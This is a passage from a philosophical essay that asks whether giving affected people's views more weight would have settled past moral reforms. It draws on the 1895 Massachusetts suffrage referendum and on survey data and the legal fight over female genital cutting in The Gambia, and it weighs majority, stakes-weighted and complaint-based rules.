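Registration had been free since the state abolished the poll tax for women in 1892, but a woman had to be able to read and write, appear before the registrars and answer their questions. According to Blackwell, she also had to apply again every year. When five women registered in South Acton, the local paper called them "brave ladies." In the whole town of Acton, 20 of the 21 registered women voted, so registration was evidently the main obstacle there.

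Women had little to gain from turning out, since the legislature could ignore the result. Some suffragists thought the exercise so pointless that they wanted to boycott it. Turnout among women had also been low in school committee elections, as opponents had long pointed out. But in 1881 the suffragist Harriet Robinson had called those elections "a palpable sham" as a test of whether women wanted to vote, because they gave women no say over how schools spent their money or ran their classes. Blackwell added that most men in Massachusetts did not vote either, except in presidential years.

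The women who voted were therefore heavily self-selected. By Blackwell's count, between 10,000 and 20,000 women registered each year for school elections, so the 23,065 who voted in 1895 may have been mostly women who were already politically active. Nearly all of them wanted more voting rights, as one would expect of people who already made the effort to use the few they had.

Each side used the percentage that suited it. Suffragists said that 96 percent of the women who voted were in favor. Francis Lowell and Charles Saunders analyzed the result in *The woman suffrage vote* for the Man Suffrage Association, which worked with the women opponents. Women opponents in Albany, New York, reprinted the analysis and put out a leaflet, *No woman suffrage vote*, which argued that women would not get the vote until most of them wanted it. In one tabulation, opponents left the women's ballots out of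 the local results, on the grounds that most women who opposed suffrage had expressed their opinion by refusing to vote.

Abbott began carefully, writing that 96 percent of women were either opposed or indifferent. A few sentences later, he no longer mentioned the indifferent ones. He described an "inflexible though generally a silent opposition" among women and said that he was speaking for these silent women. But a woman's indifference to voting was not evidence that she wanted the law to bar her neighbor from it.

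Applying the same reasoning to men shows the flaw in it. Only a third of the qualified men in Massachusetts voted against women's suffrage, so one could have claimed that the other two-thirds either supported it or did not mind. Opponents counted abstentions only when they discussed the women.

The 1895 referendum is evidence against any claim that Massachusetts women were clamoring for the vote. A large majority did not want it enough to register. A house-to-house canvass in a few towns, with separate answers for "no" and "I don't mind," would have shown how many of them opposed it.

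Massachusetts never properly polled women on whether they wanted the vote. A bill in 1913 would have let women vote on the question again, and suffragists worked against it. Ernest Bernbaum wrote in the introduction to *Anti-Suffrage Essays* (1916), a collection by Massachusetts women, that suffragists feared an official count would show how few women agreed with them. He may have been right, but they also had reason to expect that opponents would once more count every woman who didn't vote as being against suffrage. When the state held another referendum in 1915, only men could vote, and again about two-thirds of them voted "no."

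### Mill on women's apparent consent

A generation earlier, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill had answered the claim that women accepted their position. He first pointed out that many women did not accept it, and that thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. Nobody could know how many more silently wanted the vote, because women learned from childhood that such wishes were improper.

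Mill then argued that people living under a long-established power first complain about how the powerful use it, and only later object to the power itself. Many wives complained of cruel husbands, and he thought more would have done so if complaining had not been the surest way to provoke further cruelty. This explanation resembles Douglass's account of why slaves kept quiet.

But Mill thought that women's case differed from slavery. Slaveholders relied on fear to get obedience, while men also wanted affection, so they had shaped women's education to produce willing subjects. Girls learned that a good woman was submissive and lived for others. Since a woman usually depended on a husband for her income and social position, she also had good reason to become the sort of person men liked. Women brought up this way would tend to accept men's authority whether or not it was just, so their acceptance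 was poor evidence that it was. Mill's argument is an early account of what later writers called adaptive preference.

Opponents answered that this argument let a reformer overrule any woman who disagreed. If a woman's upbringing was a reason to dismiss her "no," it could be a reason to dismiss anything else she said. Massachusetts opponents complained that suffragists called indifferent women "unenlightened," which they considered an insult rather than an explanation. Mill was open to the same objection. He told the House of Commons in 1867 that if women really did not want the vote, this would only prove that an "opiate" still numbed their minds, so nothing women could have said would have counted against him. Ward and Leonard were also unlikely examples of this numbing, since they were well-read women with public careers who had heard the suffragists' arguments many times. Mill's theory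 gave no independent reason to think that upbringing had distorted their judgment more than that of the women who agreed with him.

However, the opponents' own use of the 1895 result had the same flaw. They had arranged to count women who stayed at home as being on their side and women who voted "yes" as a noisy minority.

Mill also had a better argument, which did not require him to explain away anyone's opinion. He wrote that men's knowledge of women would remain "wretchedly imperfect" until women had told everything they had to tell, which they could not do under existing conditions. He added that it was pointless to forbid women to do what they were naturally unable to do. The sensible course was to remove the legal barrier and see what women did. A woman who said she was content without a vote might be right about herself. Mill needed to reject only her further judgment that the law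 should exclude other women, and being content gave her no special authority on that.

In *Women Do Not Want It*, Alice Stone Blackwell (1912) used history to answer the objection that most women did not want the vote. Every earlier improvement in women's position, she wrote, had come from the persistence of a few, while most women were indifferent and some objected. When a merchant in Saco, Maine, first hired a saleswoman, men boycotted his store and women told him that it was a sin. Her examples show that many women can be wrong about what will be good for women, but not that a determined minority is right. The eugenicists were a determined minority too, although they wanted to do something to other people, whereas the suffragists were asking for something for themselves.

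### After women could vote

New Zealand was the first country to try Mill's experiment. In 1893 nearly 32,000 women, about a quarter of the adult women of European descent, signed a petition for the vote. Opponents in Massachusetts would have counted the other three-quarters as opposed or indifferent. Parliament gave women the vote that September. By the general election ten weeks later, 78 percent of adult women had registered, and more than 85 percent of those who registered voted. About two-thirds of all adult women therefore voted, most of whom had not signed the petition. By 1905 turnout was nearly equal, at 82 percent of registered women and 84 percent of registered men.

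Women elsewhere took longer to vote at the same rate as men. In Australia's 1903 Senate election, 40 percent of enrolled women voted, compared with 53 percent of enrolled men. *Counting Women's Ballots* (2016), by the political scientists Kevin Corder and Christina Wolbrecht, estimates that 36 percent of women in ten American states voted in the 1920 presidential election, compared with 68 percent of men. The gap narrowed over the following decades, and American women have voted at higher rates than men in every presidential election since 1980.

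Because nobody forced these women to vote, the turnout figures are better evidence than praise from people who could not have undone a change. They do not prove that the women had wanted the vote all along, since some may have come to value it only after they had it, and others voted out of duty. The figures also show how little one can infer from women's silence before a reform. The same woman might not register to vote on an advisory question, yet vote when it would help to choose a government.

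Reports from the first American states to enfranchise women are weaker evidence than they appear, because suffragists mostly quoted officials. Blackwell cited the governors of Wyoming, where women had voted since 1869, along with judges and newspapers. All said that the system worked well, but the governors had an obvious reason to say so because they needed women's votes.

The actions of women in Utah are more revealing. They voted from 1870 until 1887, when Congress took the right away as part of its campaign against polygamy. Utah women then organized to get it back. On November 5, 1895, the same day Massachusetts voted "no," Utah's voters approved a state constitution that restored it, by 31,305 votes to 7,607 according to Ballotpedia. The women who campaigned for the right had lived both with and without the vote, as hardly any woman in Massachusetts had.

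Massachusetts opponents treated women's failure to vote as a reason to exclude them, but officials elsewhere sometimes objected when women did vote. Women in three Kentucky cities could vote on school matters until 1902, when a question of great concern to Black residents came up and more Black women than white women voted. Because of that turnout, the legislature promptly took the right away from all the women in those cities.

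Enfranchisement also tested the opponents' claim that women already had enough influence. If they did, giving them the vote should have changed little. An American observer who studied New Zealand sixteen years after women gained the vote thought it had changed little there, apart from strengthening the campaign against alcohol. But in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the economist Grant Miller compared American states that enfranchised women at different times, and found that public health spending rose soon afterward and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent. Many opponents had worked for years to improve children's health through charity and persuasion, and Miller's results suggest that legislators gave the cause more attention once women could vote.

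According to Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history site, the opponents' association dissolved soon after the Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote in 1920. Many of its former supporters registered to vote. One told the *Boston Globe* that September that she hadn't believed in suffrage, but that she was now "doing my political duty," just as she had when she fought against it. She had not changed her mind about the reform, but she had always thought of voting as a duty, and the amendment extended that duty to her.

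Some British opponents changed their minds. Violet Markham, who had spoken against women's suffrage at a rally in the Albert Hall in 1912, ran for Parliament in 1918, at the first general election in which women could vote or stand. Beatrice Webb publicly withdrew her opposition in 1906. In her memoir, *My Apprenticeship* (1926), she called signing the 1889 Appeal a false step. She gave several reasons for signing, including her dislike of the suffragists' tone, but she thought the underlying reason was that she had never suffered from the disadvantages of being a woman herself.

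## Female genital cutting, where many affected women defend the practice

Female genital cutting means removing part or all of a girl's external genitals, or otherwise injuring them, for non-medical reasons. In milder forms the cutter removes part of the clitoris, and in the most severe form also closes most of the vaginal opening. More than 230 million living women and girls have undergone it, according to UNICEF figures in ABC News' *Meet Gambia's fathers fighting against female genital cutting* (2026), and 59 countries have banned it. Reformers call it mutilation and want it to end everywhere. Human Rights Watch's *Gambia's Supreme Court to Decide on FGM Ban* (2026) classes it as torture and warns of infections, complications in childbirth and death.

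Many women who have undergone genital cutting defend it. Like the Massachusetts women who campaigned against women's suffrage, they are numerous and can speak for themselves, but they are defending a practice that adults perform on children.

### What women tell survey interviewers

Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys speak to thousands of women aged 15 to 49 in each country and ask whether cutting should continue or stop, and the answers vary greatly.

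| Country | Survey | Women who had undergone cutting | Women who wanted it to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 2018 | 89% | 76% |
| Guinea | 2018 | 95% | 65% |
| The Gambia | 2019–20 | 73% | 46% |
| Ethiopia | 2016 | 65% | 18% |
| Burkina Faso | 2010 | 76% | 9% |

Most women in Mali and Guinea favored keeping the practice, while most in Ethiopia and Burkina Faso favored ending it. All four majorities would hold if only women who had been cut were counted. In Burkina Faso, for instance, supporters would make up only about 12 percent of cut women even if every supporter had been cut.

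Somji's *Navigating the politics of backlash* (2025) reports that in The Gambia, a small and mostly Muslim country in West Africa, 46 percent of women wanted cutting to continue and 46 percent wanted it to stop. But only about 32 percent of cut women wanted it to stop, so roughly 84 percent of uncut women must have wanted that for the overall figure to reach 46 percent. This means that around 60 percent of cut women wanted the practice to continue.

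It isn't obvious whether cut or uncut women are better judges of the practice. Cut women have lived with the result, but most were cut too young to remember life without it. Uncut women do know that life, but many come from families that never practiced cutting, so their opposition may owe as much to upbringing as cut women's support does.

Younger women are more critical of cutting. In Egypt, Guinea and Sierra Leone, adolescent girls are at least 50 percent more likely than older women to oppose it, though this is a relative difference and most girls could still approve. Part of the gap might arise because women come to favor the practice as they age. Aging cannot explain all of it, because in the countries where cutting is most common, the share of women and girls who want it to stop has doubled in two decades, from 27 to 54 percent.

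The survey question is also limited because it does not cover whether cutting should be illegal. A woman who wants cutting to stop may not want the police to arrest her mother for it. The question also leaves out how old the girl should be and how much the cutter may remove. Mali and Burkina Faso share a long border, and cutting a baby does her the same injury on either side of it, even though the majority view differs. A legislator can therefore learn from the majorities what women would have decided, but not whether they would have been right.

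### Pressure from neighbors and from the law

Women may hide their opposition to cutting where everyone around them expects girls to be cut. End FGM European Network's *Majority of men and women oppose Female Genital Mutilation* cites UNICEF's warning that people often conceal their wish to end the practice. A mother who criticizes cutting may seem to be insulting her own mother or saying that her daughter will be unmarriageable.

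Where the practice is illegal, people have a reason to hide their support. Gambian law punishes anyone who promotes cutting, and in 2026 a street vendor near the capital would defend it to the Associated Press only anonymously. The share of Gambian women in favor fell from 65 percent in 2013 to 46 percent in 2020. The country banned cutting between the two surveys, so some of the fall could be supporters hiding their views. However, no court convicted anyone until 2023, and nearly half the women still told a stranger that they approved, so they probably weren't very afraid of the law. Fear of the law cannot explain women's answers in Mali, which UNICEF lists among the four countries in West and Central Africa with data on cutting but no law against it.

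Researchers can measure this kind of concealment with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a statement supporting cutting. The difference between the two average counts estimates support for cutting without any respondent revealing her own view. Elisabetta De Cao and Clemens Lutz tried this in Ethiopia, where cutting is illegal. Among women without schooling, and among women reached by a campaign against cutting, estimated support was higher with the list than when an interviewer asked directly. Because of this interviewer effect, campaigners who survey people they have just spoken to will probably overstate their success.

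The size of either pressure is unknown in most countries, but the margins show how much misreporting it would take to change the result. Overturning Mali's majority would require more than a third of the women who declared support to be secretly opposed or undecided. In The Gambia, a few in every hundred would be enough to break the tie.

### The women who defend it

In December 2025 Mariama Njie, a Gambian housewife who had been cut as a child and had then cut girls for about 15 years, defended the practice before her country's Supreme Court. allAfrica's *Female Circumcision Is Part of Our Culture, Religion, Witness Tells Supreme Court* (2025) reports her testimony that the work had passed from her grandmother to her mother and then to her. She called it "cleaning" and said it involved removing a small part of the clitoris with a razor blade sterilized in boiling water. She said it was important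 in Islam and part of raising a child, and that it came with lessons in respect for elders. She also said that neither she nor her relatives had been harmed, that children were playing again within hours, and that a sickly child would get better afterward.

Under cross-examination she agreed that the girls had not consented. She had sometimes cut 30 or 40 in a day, and she had no records.

Njie is a good witness to her own health and to what the practice means to the women who carry it on, but a much weaker one to what happened to the girls. She saw them for a few hours, so she would not have seen later complications, such as trouble giving birth twenty years afterward. She also had a strong motive not to notice harm, since she would have had to admit causing it to hundreds of children.

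Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist from a Sierra Leonean family, defends the practice in her essay *Rites and Wrongs* (2000). She grew up largely in the United States and went to Sierra Leone as an adult to join the women's society that performs the cutting. She argues that women run the society, that initiation gives them standing and solidarity, and that outsiders are wrong to see it as a way for men to control women's sexuality. Ahmadu had sexual experience before the operation and reports that it did not reduce her enjoyment of sex. She also asks why Western critics accept the circumcision of boys.

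Very few witnesses can compare being cut with being uncut, as Ahmadu can. Her account counts against the claim that cutting always destroys sexual pleasure, though it cannot show what usually happens. She also chose the operation when she was old enough to understand it, which the girls Njie cut could not do.

### The women who campaign against it, and the medical evidence

Other women describe lasting damage. In allAfrica's *Gambian Women Tell of Lifelong Pain After FGM* (2026), two women, Njemmeh Jallow and Aminata Cham, say that being cut as girls still affects their lives, including marriage and childbirth. Jallow, who is 23, was too young at the time to understand what was happening or why. Nabaneh (2026) points out in *Women's activism in the context of religious counter-mobilisation* that many leaders of the Gambian campaign against cutting have been cut themselves. It is hard to dismiss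 them as foreigners who don't understand the culture, although foreign donors fund many of their organizations.

Some women have symptoms they do not think to report. Maimuna Baldeh, from the east of The Gambia, told the Associated Press that she had always had serious pain during menstruation and "thought it was normal." Nearly all the women in her region have undergone cutting, so she had few uncut women to compare herself with. She connected the pain with cutting only when her daughter Bintou's pain became so bad that the family had to take her to the emergency ward every month, and a doctor attributed it to cutting. The doctor could have been wrong about one patient, since many uncut women have painful periods too. But if an interviewer had asked Maimuna ten years earlier whether cutting had harmed her, she would sincerely have said no. Njie, who reported perfect health, may also have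 symptoms that she considers normal.

Medical studies can find harms that no individual could detect. The best-known one, which the World Health Organization published in *The Lancet* in 2006, followed more than 28,000 women who gave birth in hospitals in six African countries. Babies of women with the most severe form of cutting were 55 percent more likely to be stillborn or die soon after birth than babies of uncut women. The increase was 32 percent for the intermediate form and 15 percent for the mildest, though the 15 percent increase could have been chance. A mother cannot tell from her own baby's death or survival whether cutting raised the risk.

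The figures also partly support defenders, because the risk in childbirth depends heavily on how much the cutter removes. If Njie did what she described, she may have caused few of the deaths in delivery rooms. The mildest form still involves pain, bleeding and the loss of healthy tissue, and it can go badly wrong. In August 2025 a one-month-old Gambian girl, Sarjo Conteh, bled to death after being cut.

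### The attempt to repeal The Gambia's ban

Yahya Jammeh, then dictator of the Gambia, banned cutting in 2015. Somji suggests he did so partly to please foreign donors, and many Gambians associated the law with his rule. In August 2023 a court convicted three women (a cutter and two mothers) over the cutting of eight young girls. A prominent imam, Abdoulie Fatty, paid their fines, and the country's Supreme Islamic Council issued a religious ruling defending the practice. In March 2024 Almameh Gibba, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to lift the ban.

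Lawmakers voted 42 to 4 to send the bill to a committee for further consultation, which some foreign observers misread as a sign that repeal was almost certain. Somji found that politicians who privately opposed cutting welcomed the delay.

More than 15 women who had undergone cutting spoke about its effects during the consultations. *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban* (Touray, 2026), a first-hand account by a leader of that campaign, records that others had been ready to testify but stayed silent because the atmosphere had become too threatening. Some religious women's organizations campaigned for repeal, and cutters, who are often respected elders, also had influence. *NA adopts report of Joint committee's on Women's Amendment Bill* (Ceesay, 2024) reports Gibba's complaint that only three of the 94 groups and people consulted were main Islamic associations.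 He also objected that the committee wrote of "mutilation" when the law said "circumcision." For learning what affected women thought, however, the number of ordinary women who supported cutting mattered more than the number of Islamic associations, and Gibba's complaint did not mention these women.

The committee recommended keeping the ban. On July 15, 2024, parliament rejected every clause of the bill, two of them by 34 votes to 19. Only five of parliament's 58 members were women. Nabaneh credits the survivors with helping to persuade undecided lawmakers. They may have, but Islamic scholars in Cairo had also told legislators that Islam did not require cutting, and donors had privately threatened to withdraw money. Party loyalty mattered too. Taylor's *How Gambia MPs Voted on Report Proposing FGM/C Ban be Maintained* shows that the president's party supported the committee's report, while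 most of the main opposition party's members voted against it.

Gibba and seven other plaintiffs then challenged the ban in the Supreme Court, arguing that it violates their constitutional rights to culture and religion. Fatty and Njie testified for them. Their last witness, a woman living in the United States, could not attend, according to The Point's *Supreme Court rejects plaintiffs' bid to expunge National Assembly records* (2026). In July 2026 the government began its defense with a parliamentary clerk and an official from the gender ministry. The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026) reports that another government witness, the head of the main teaching hospital, linked cutting to infections, complications in childbirth and maternal deaths. The court had not ruled by November 30, 2026.

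### Girls whom nobody can ask

A ban can't undo the cutting a woman has already undergone, but she still has a stake in whether it is repealed. She may want her daughter to be cut as she was, and under a ban she could go to prison for it. But the girl is the one who will lose part of her body, and she usually can't be consulted. More than half of Gambian girls aged 5 to 9 have already undergone cutting, and Bintou Baldeh was three weeks old when she was cut. Activists told Touray's campaign that the ban has led families to cut girls even younger, because they believe that infants heal faster and that cutting them leaves less evidence. An infant can't refuse, as an eight-year-old might.

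The survey suggests that a girl in The Gambia will probably approve of the practice as an adult if she is cut and oppose it if she is not. Parents could therefore justify either decision by predicting that she will later agree with it. This prediction also assumes that her generation will think like the last, although opinion among Gambian women has been changing quickly.

A better reason to wait is that cutting is permanent, whereas a woman who grew up uncut and regrets it could still have the operation, if the law allowed it for adults. A third of cut Gambian women want the practice to stop, and they cannot undo their own cutting.

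Defenders can answer that a girl who waits may face years of ridicule. Njie told the court that her culture discourages girls from growing up uncut. The ridicule is a real harm, but it comes from other people's expectations and shrinks as more families stop cutting. Defenders can also say that parents make many permanent decisions for their children, including circumcising their sons. That comparison is a good reason to ask whether boys should be able to wait as well, but it does not show that girls should be denied the chance to wait.

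During the Gambian debate, some lawmakers wanted to make cutting "a matter of choice." Repealing the ban would have let families choose for their daughters, whereas a ban that applied only to children would let women choose cutting for themselves as adults, as Ahmadu did.

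## Would weighting affected people have given the right answer?

Giving affected people more weight could mean taking a vote among them, letting those with the most at stake decide, or investigating whenever some of them complain. These methods would have led to different answers. A fair comparison requires stating each rule in advance and applying it only to evidence that people had at the time. Suitable cutoff dates are 1845 for American slavery, when Douglass published his *Narrative*; 1934 for sterilization in California, when Whitney's book came out; November 1895 for votes for women in Massachusetts; and July 2024 for female genital cutting in The Gambia, when parliament refused to repeal the ban.

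A rule gets a case right if it leads to the conclusion that slavery should end, that surgeons should not sterilize people without their consent, that women should have the vote, or that adults should not cut girls too young to decide. Hardly anyone now disputes the answers on slavery, sterilization and the vote. Gambians still disagree about cutting, so "right" in that case means only that the rule's result matches the reformers' view.

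### Five rules

1. Majority rule: count every affected person once and follow the larger side.
2. Stakes weighting: give each affected person's judgment a weight that grows with how much the decision affects them, and follow the side with the greater total weight.
3. Experience of both: follow the majority of people who have lived under both arrangements.
4. Complaint rule: when people report serious harm from something others do to them or deny them, investigate, even if very few complain. Until the investigation ends, suspend any treatment that nobody can undo and that the person has not agreed to.
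5. Disinterest: count only people who will neither gain nor lose from the decision.

Under the complaint rule, a complaint starts an inquiry but does not settle it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) describe a similar "democratic tripwire": if a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, something may be wrong and someone should investigate. The disinterest rule is cruder than Rawls's account of a competent judge because he also required a fair hearing for everyone concerned.

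Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose weighting votes by stakes, so that each person's power over a decision is proportional to their stake in it. A stake is the difference the decision makes to a person's interests, so strong feelings alone don't give someone a stake. In a choice between x and y, a person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where I(x) is how well their interests fare under option x, and f is a function that makes a gain count for more when the person is badly off.

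If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winning side is the one whose members gain more in total than the others lose. The vote therefore always picks the option with the higher sum of f(I). Its results also cannot form a cycle, whereas ordinary majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose that sterilizing a patient would cost her 100 units of well-being and save 60 taxpayers 1 unit each. In an equal vote the taxpayers win by 60 to 1, and in a weighted vote they lose by 60 to 100. But weighting only raises the number of taxpayers needed to outvote her, and 150 would be enough. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this result by treating a person's body as a matter in which only she has a stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want weights to follow stakes, but they add a ban on sacrificing some people's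 vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. Both proposals protect the patient through an additional principle about rights, not through the arithmetic.

Someone also has to decide who counts as affected. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. He thinks this does no harm because people with no interest in the outcome will vote at random and cancel each other out, though he concedes that it would matter if they did not. But people with no stake in a moral reform do not vote at random. Many who had no stake in a patient's operation had firm opinions about whether she should have children. An equal vote among everyone in Goodin's electorate would therefore come close to ordinary public opinion, which reformers were trying to correct. The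 narrower test of whose body, liberty, status or livelihood would directly change is more useful here.

### The rules applied

| Rule | Slavery, United States, 1845 | Sterilization, California, 1934 | Votes for women, Massachusetts, 1895 | Cutting girls, The Gambia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | No answer | Wrong | No answer | Tie |
| Stakes weighting | Right | Right, if applied to one patient at a time | Right | Depends on who speaks for the girl |
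| Experience of both | Right | Wrong | Right | Almost no judges |
| Complaint rule | Right | Right | Investigate, with no clear result | Right |
| Disinterest | Partly right | Wrong | No judges | Right, but circular |

Majority rule among affected people does worst. Nobody had counted slaves' opinions in 1845, and what slaves told strangers was nearly worthless as evidence. Even a count of honest answers could have favored slavery, because white people outnumbered slaves in the slave states by about two to one. Most of them owned no slaves, but slavery gave them a higher status, so abolition arguably affected them all. For sterilization, the only figures came from the eugenicists, who found regret in just one-seventh of their compulsory cases. In Massachusetts, women's support for suffrage could have been anywhere from 4 to more than 99 percent. Men were also affected, since suffrage would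 shrink their share of power, and the proposal lost if their ballots are included. Gambian women were evenly divided, and nobody asked girls for their views.

Weighting votes by stakes solves the problem that slaves were outnumbered. Even if every white Southerner voted against abolition, slaves would win if the average slave had more than twice as much at stake as the average white person, and someone whom an owner could whip or sell certainly did. But as Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, a stake measures how much a decision matters to people, not which way they would vote. A legislator who believed that slaves were content and gave that contentment extra weight would have been more confident in the wrong answer. The rule works for slavery only if one learns what slaves wanted from people who were free to say it.

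The same danger arises with sterilization, because giving extra weight to the satisfied patients in the survey would have favored the program. Applying the rule to one patient at a time avoids this. Concepcion Ruiz, who sued California officials in 1930, had far more at stake in her own operation than anyone else, and she had objected to it. Eugenicists would have answered that taxpayers and future generations had stakes too, but the size of those stakes depended on a theory of heredity that many scientists doubted.

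Weighting people by their stakes answers the question of women's suffrage without a survey of women. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, adult citizens should have about equal power over ordinary laws because those laws affect them about equally. A woman who did not care about voting had the same stake in property and child custody laws as her neighbor.

In the case of cutting, the girl has the largest stake but is too young to speak. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give her share of power to a trustee, the person most likely to take correct account of her interests. Goodin observes that guardians are usually close family, and in The Gambia that may well be a mother who wants her cut, whereas a doctor might refuse. Giving cut women extra weight would not settle the question either, since about 60 percent of them wanted the practice to continue. Angell and Huseby describe how such weighting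 can go wrong when badly-off voters have a mistaken idea of justice. These voters get more weight, use it to elect someone who makes them worse off, and so get even more weight at the next election. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call it a particularly difficult case when women support decisions that keep them in a dominated position.

Mill proposed something like the experience rule for comparing pleasures. The rule works well for slavery, because fugitives and freed people had lived both in slavery and in freedom and hardly any asked to go back, while slaveholders had never been slaves. It also works for women's suffrage if we look beyond Massachusetts. Utah women voted for 17 years, lost the right and campaigned to recover it, and women in New Zealand turned out in large numbers at their first election in 1893.

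The rule fails for sterilization. The patients in the eugenicists' survey had experienced life before and after the operation, so they qualify as judges, and most did not report regret. But people who cannot undo a change have a reason to accept it. Most women who underwent genital cutting cannot compare because they were too young to remember life before it. Ahmadu can compare and defends the practice, but she chose it as an adult.

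An inquiry under the complaint rule counts as right if the available evidence would have pointed to the right answer. Investigators of slavery could have read the runaway advertisements and the laws that kept slaves out of court. California officials could have postponed sterilizations while they investigated complaints like Ruiz's. The delay would have done little harm, because the patients could still have been sterilized later. Likewise, a girl who has not been cut can still be cut later. Gambians who object to the ban on cutting also deserve an investigation, but suspending the ban during it would permit irreversible cutting.

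The complaint rule is weakest in the case of women's suffrage, because there was no irreversible treatment to suspend. Massachusetts legislators had also listened to women's petitions for decades, and the 1895 referendum was an inquiry into what women wanted, though a poor one. Complaints can force a legislature to look into a question without ensuring that it does so competently.

The disinterest rule excludes slaves and slaveholders, and leaves people such as the British public. According to Tam, British defenders of the slave trade avoided questions of justice and relied on economic arguments, because human bondage offended religious and secular feeling. Disinterested opinion was therefore right in principle. But the campaign that formed in 1787 aimed only at the trade. Ottobah Cugoano, a former slave who belonged to a Black abolitionist group called the Sons of Africa, wanted to end slavery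 itself, which made him an outlier in the movement. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 but did not free the slaves until the 1830s. The rule would have excluded Cugoano as an interested party, even though his judgment was better than the campaign's.

Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to allow Carrie Buck's sterilization, though they had nothing to gain from it. Counting only people with nothing to gain or lose would have left nobody to decide on women's suffrage in Massachusetts, because it affected the power of nearly every adult there. For genital cutting, that rule leaves mainly foreigners, most of whom oppose the practice. Their opinion is also a large part of the reason for calling opposition "right."

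### How much a complaint is worth

Majority rule treats a report of contentment and a complaint as equally strong evidence on opposite sides, but one is often stronger than the other. A report is evidence that a practice is wrong to the extent that people would be more likely to make it if the practice were wrong than if it were acceptable.

| | Share who say they are content if the practice is wrong | Share who say so if it is acceptable | What one report of contentment favors | What one complaint favors |
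|---|---|---|---|---|
| People risk punishment for complaining | 90% | 95% | "Acceptable," by 1.06 to 1 | "Wrong," by 2 to 1 |
| People can speak freely | 30% | 90% | "Acceptable," by 3 to 1 | "Wrong," by 7 to 1 |

Where people risk punishment, 95 percent say they are content if the practice is acceptable and 90 percent say so if it is wrong. The ratio is only 1.06, so saying this is almost no evidence. Complaints are stronger evidence because 10 percent of people complain if the practice is wrong and 5 percent if it is acceptable, a ratio of 2 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would be 51 percent confident that the practice was acceptable after hearing one person say they were content, or 67 percent confident that it was wrong after hearing one complaint. Where people can speak freely, the same calculation gives 75 and 88 percent.

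If the reports are independent, one can multiply the ratios. Under threat of punishment, it takes about 13 reports of contentment to cancel one complaint. Suppose 92 of 100 people say they are content and 8 complain. On these figures, the survey favors "wrong" by about 1.8 to 1, even though the practice would win overwhelmingly by majority rule, because 92 percent is closer to what one would expect if the practice were wrong. Where people can speak freely, two reports of contentment outweigh one complaint.

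Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, makes a related point about treating a lack of resistance as consent. People may put up little resistance because they have agreed, but also because they have no way out or would lose too much by opposing the decision.

On these figures a complaint made under threat is weaker evidence than one made freely, because fear silences six-sevenths of the people who would complain of a wrong practice but only half of those who would complain of an acceptable one. This seems to conflict with the idea that a complaint made at real risk deserves more belief. If fear mostly deterred people with minor grievances, so that only 1 percent complained of an acceptable practice, a complaint would favor "wrong" by 10 to 1. Risk therefore makes a complaint more credible only when it discourages mistaken or trivial complaints more than serious ones. That is plausible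 for slaves, whose owners might sell them for complaining, but not for people who have stopped complaining because they have lost hope.

The multiplication is valid only if each report adds new evidence. Suppose 100 slaves on one plantation all say they are content. Treating their answers as independent gives odds of more than 200 to 1 that slavery there is acceptable. But if the overseer sold someone last month for grumbling, that one event may explain all 100 answers. Anyone who knew about the sale and heard the first answer could have predicted the other 99, so together the answers are worth little more than one report.

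Statisticians can roughly correct for this when they estimate a percentage. If the correlation between any two answers is r, then n answers carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. A hundred answers are equivalent to about nine independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. The satisfied Californians had all answered the same eugenicists, so interviewing more of them in the same way would not have helped much.

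Complaints can also share a source, since abolitionist editors chose which fugitives to publish and campaign groups choose which survivors to bring before a parliament. The case against slavery was strong because its evidence came from people with different motives. A fugitive from Maryland, a slaveholder advertising for a runaway in North Carolina and a hostile neighbor in Delaware were unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

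### Kitcher on complaints and silence

The complaint rule resembles a method that the philosopher Philip Kitcher set out in *Moral Progress* (2021), drawing on the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. His summary of the method in *A method for moral progress* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of moral problem that societies face. In problems of exclusion, oppressed people complain and others ignore them. In problems of false consciousness, oppressed people have adopted their society's judgments and do not protest.

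Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the eleven principles of the method. A situation is provisionally a moral problem if anyone resents that accepted morality permits it. If the problem is urgent, it should prompt an inquiry, ideally a conversation that represents everyone with a stake, uses the best available information, and requires participants to engage with one another's views. A change counts as progress if it would survive an endless series of such inquiries.

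Another of Kitcher's principles requires a separate inquiry when someone argues that complaints deserve no sympathy because of what the complainers are suited for. In California, following this principle would have required officials to investigate the label "feebleminded" before using it to dismiss a patient's objection.

To address false consciousness, Kitcher wants societies to review their restrictions on groups periodically, even when nobody complains. They should start with the restrictions that would cause the most suffering and confinement if the reasons for them turned out to be bad. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) objects that people diagnose false consciousness only in hindsight. If everyone in a society accepts a restriction, nobody there has a reason to think it needs reviewing. If some people protest, the problem is exclusion, and there is no need to diagnose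 false consciousness in the others.

The objection helps in the case of the vote. Since thousands of women were asking for it, a legislator did not have to decide whether Ward or Leonard had false consciousness, as Mill's remark about an "opiate" implied. All four practices had critics among the people they affected, so none was a case of complete silence.

But people can sometimes discover a moral problem without being told about it, so the objection's claim that they almost never can goes too far. Medical researchers found more stillbirths among cut women, a harm that no individual mother could have reported. Kitcher's periodic reviews make the most sense where investigators can look for harms like this, which people may suffer without knowing the cause.

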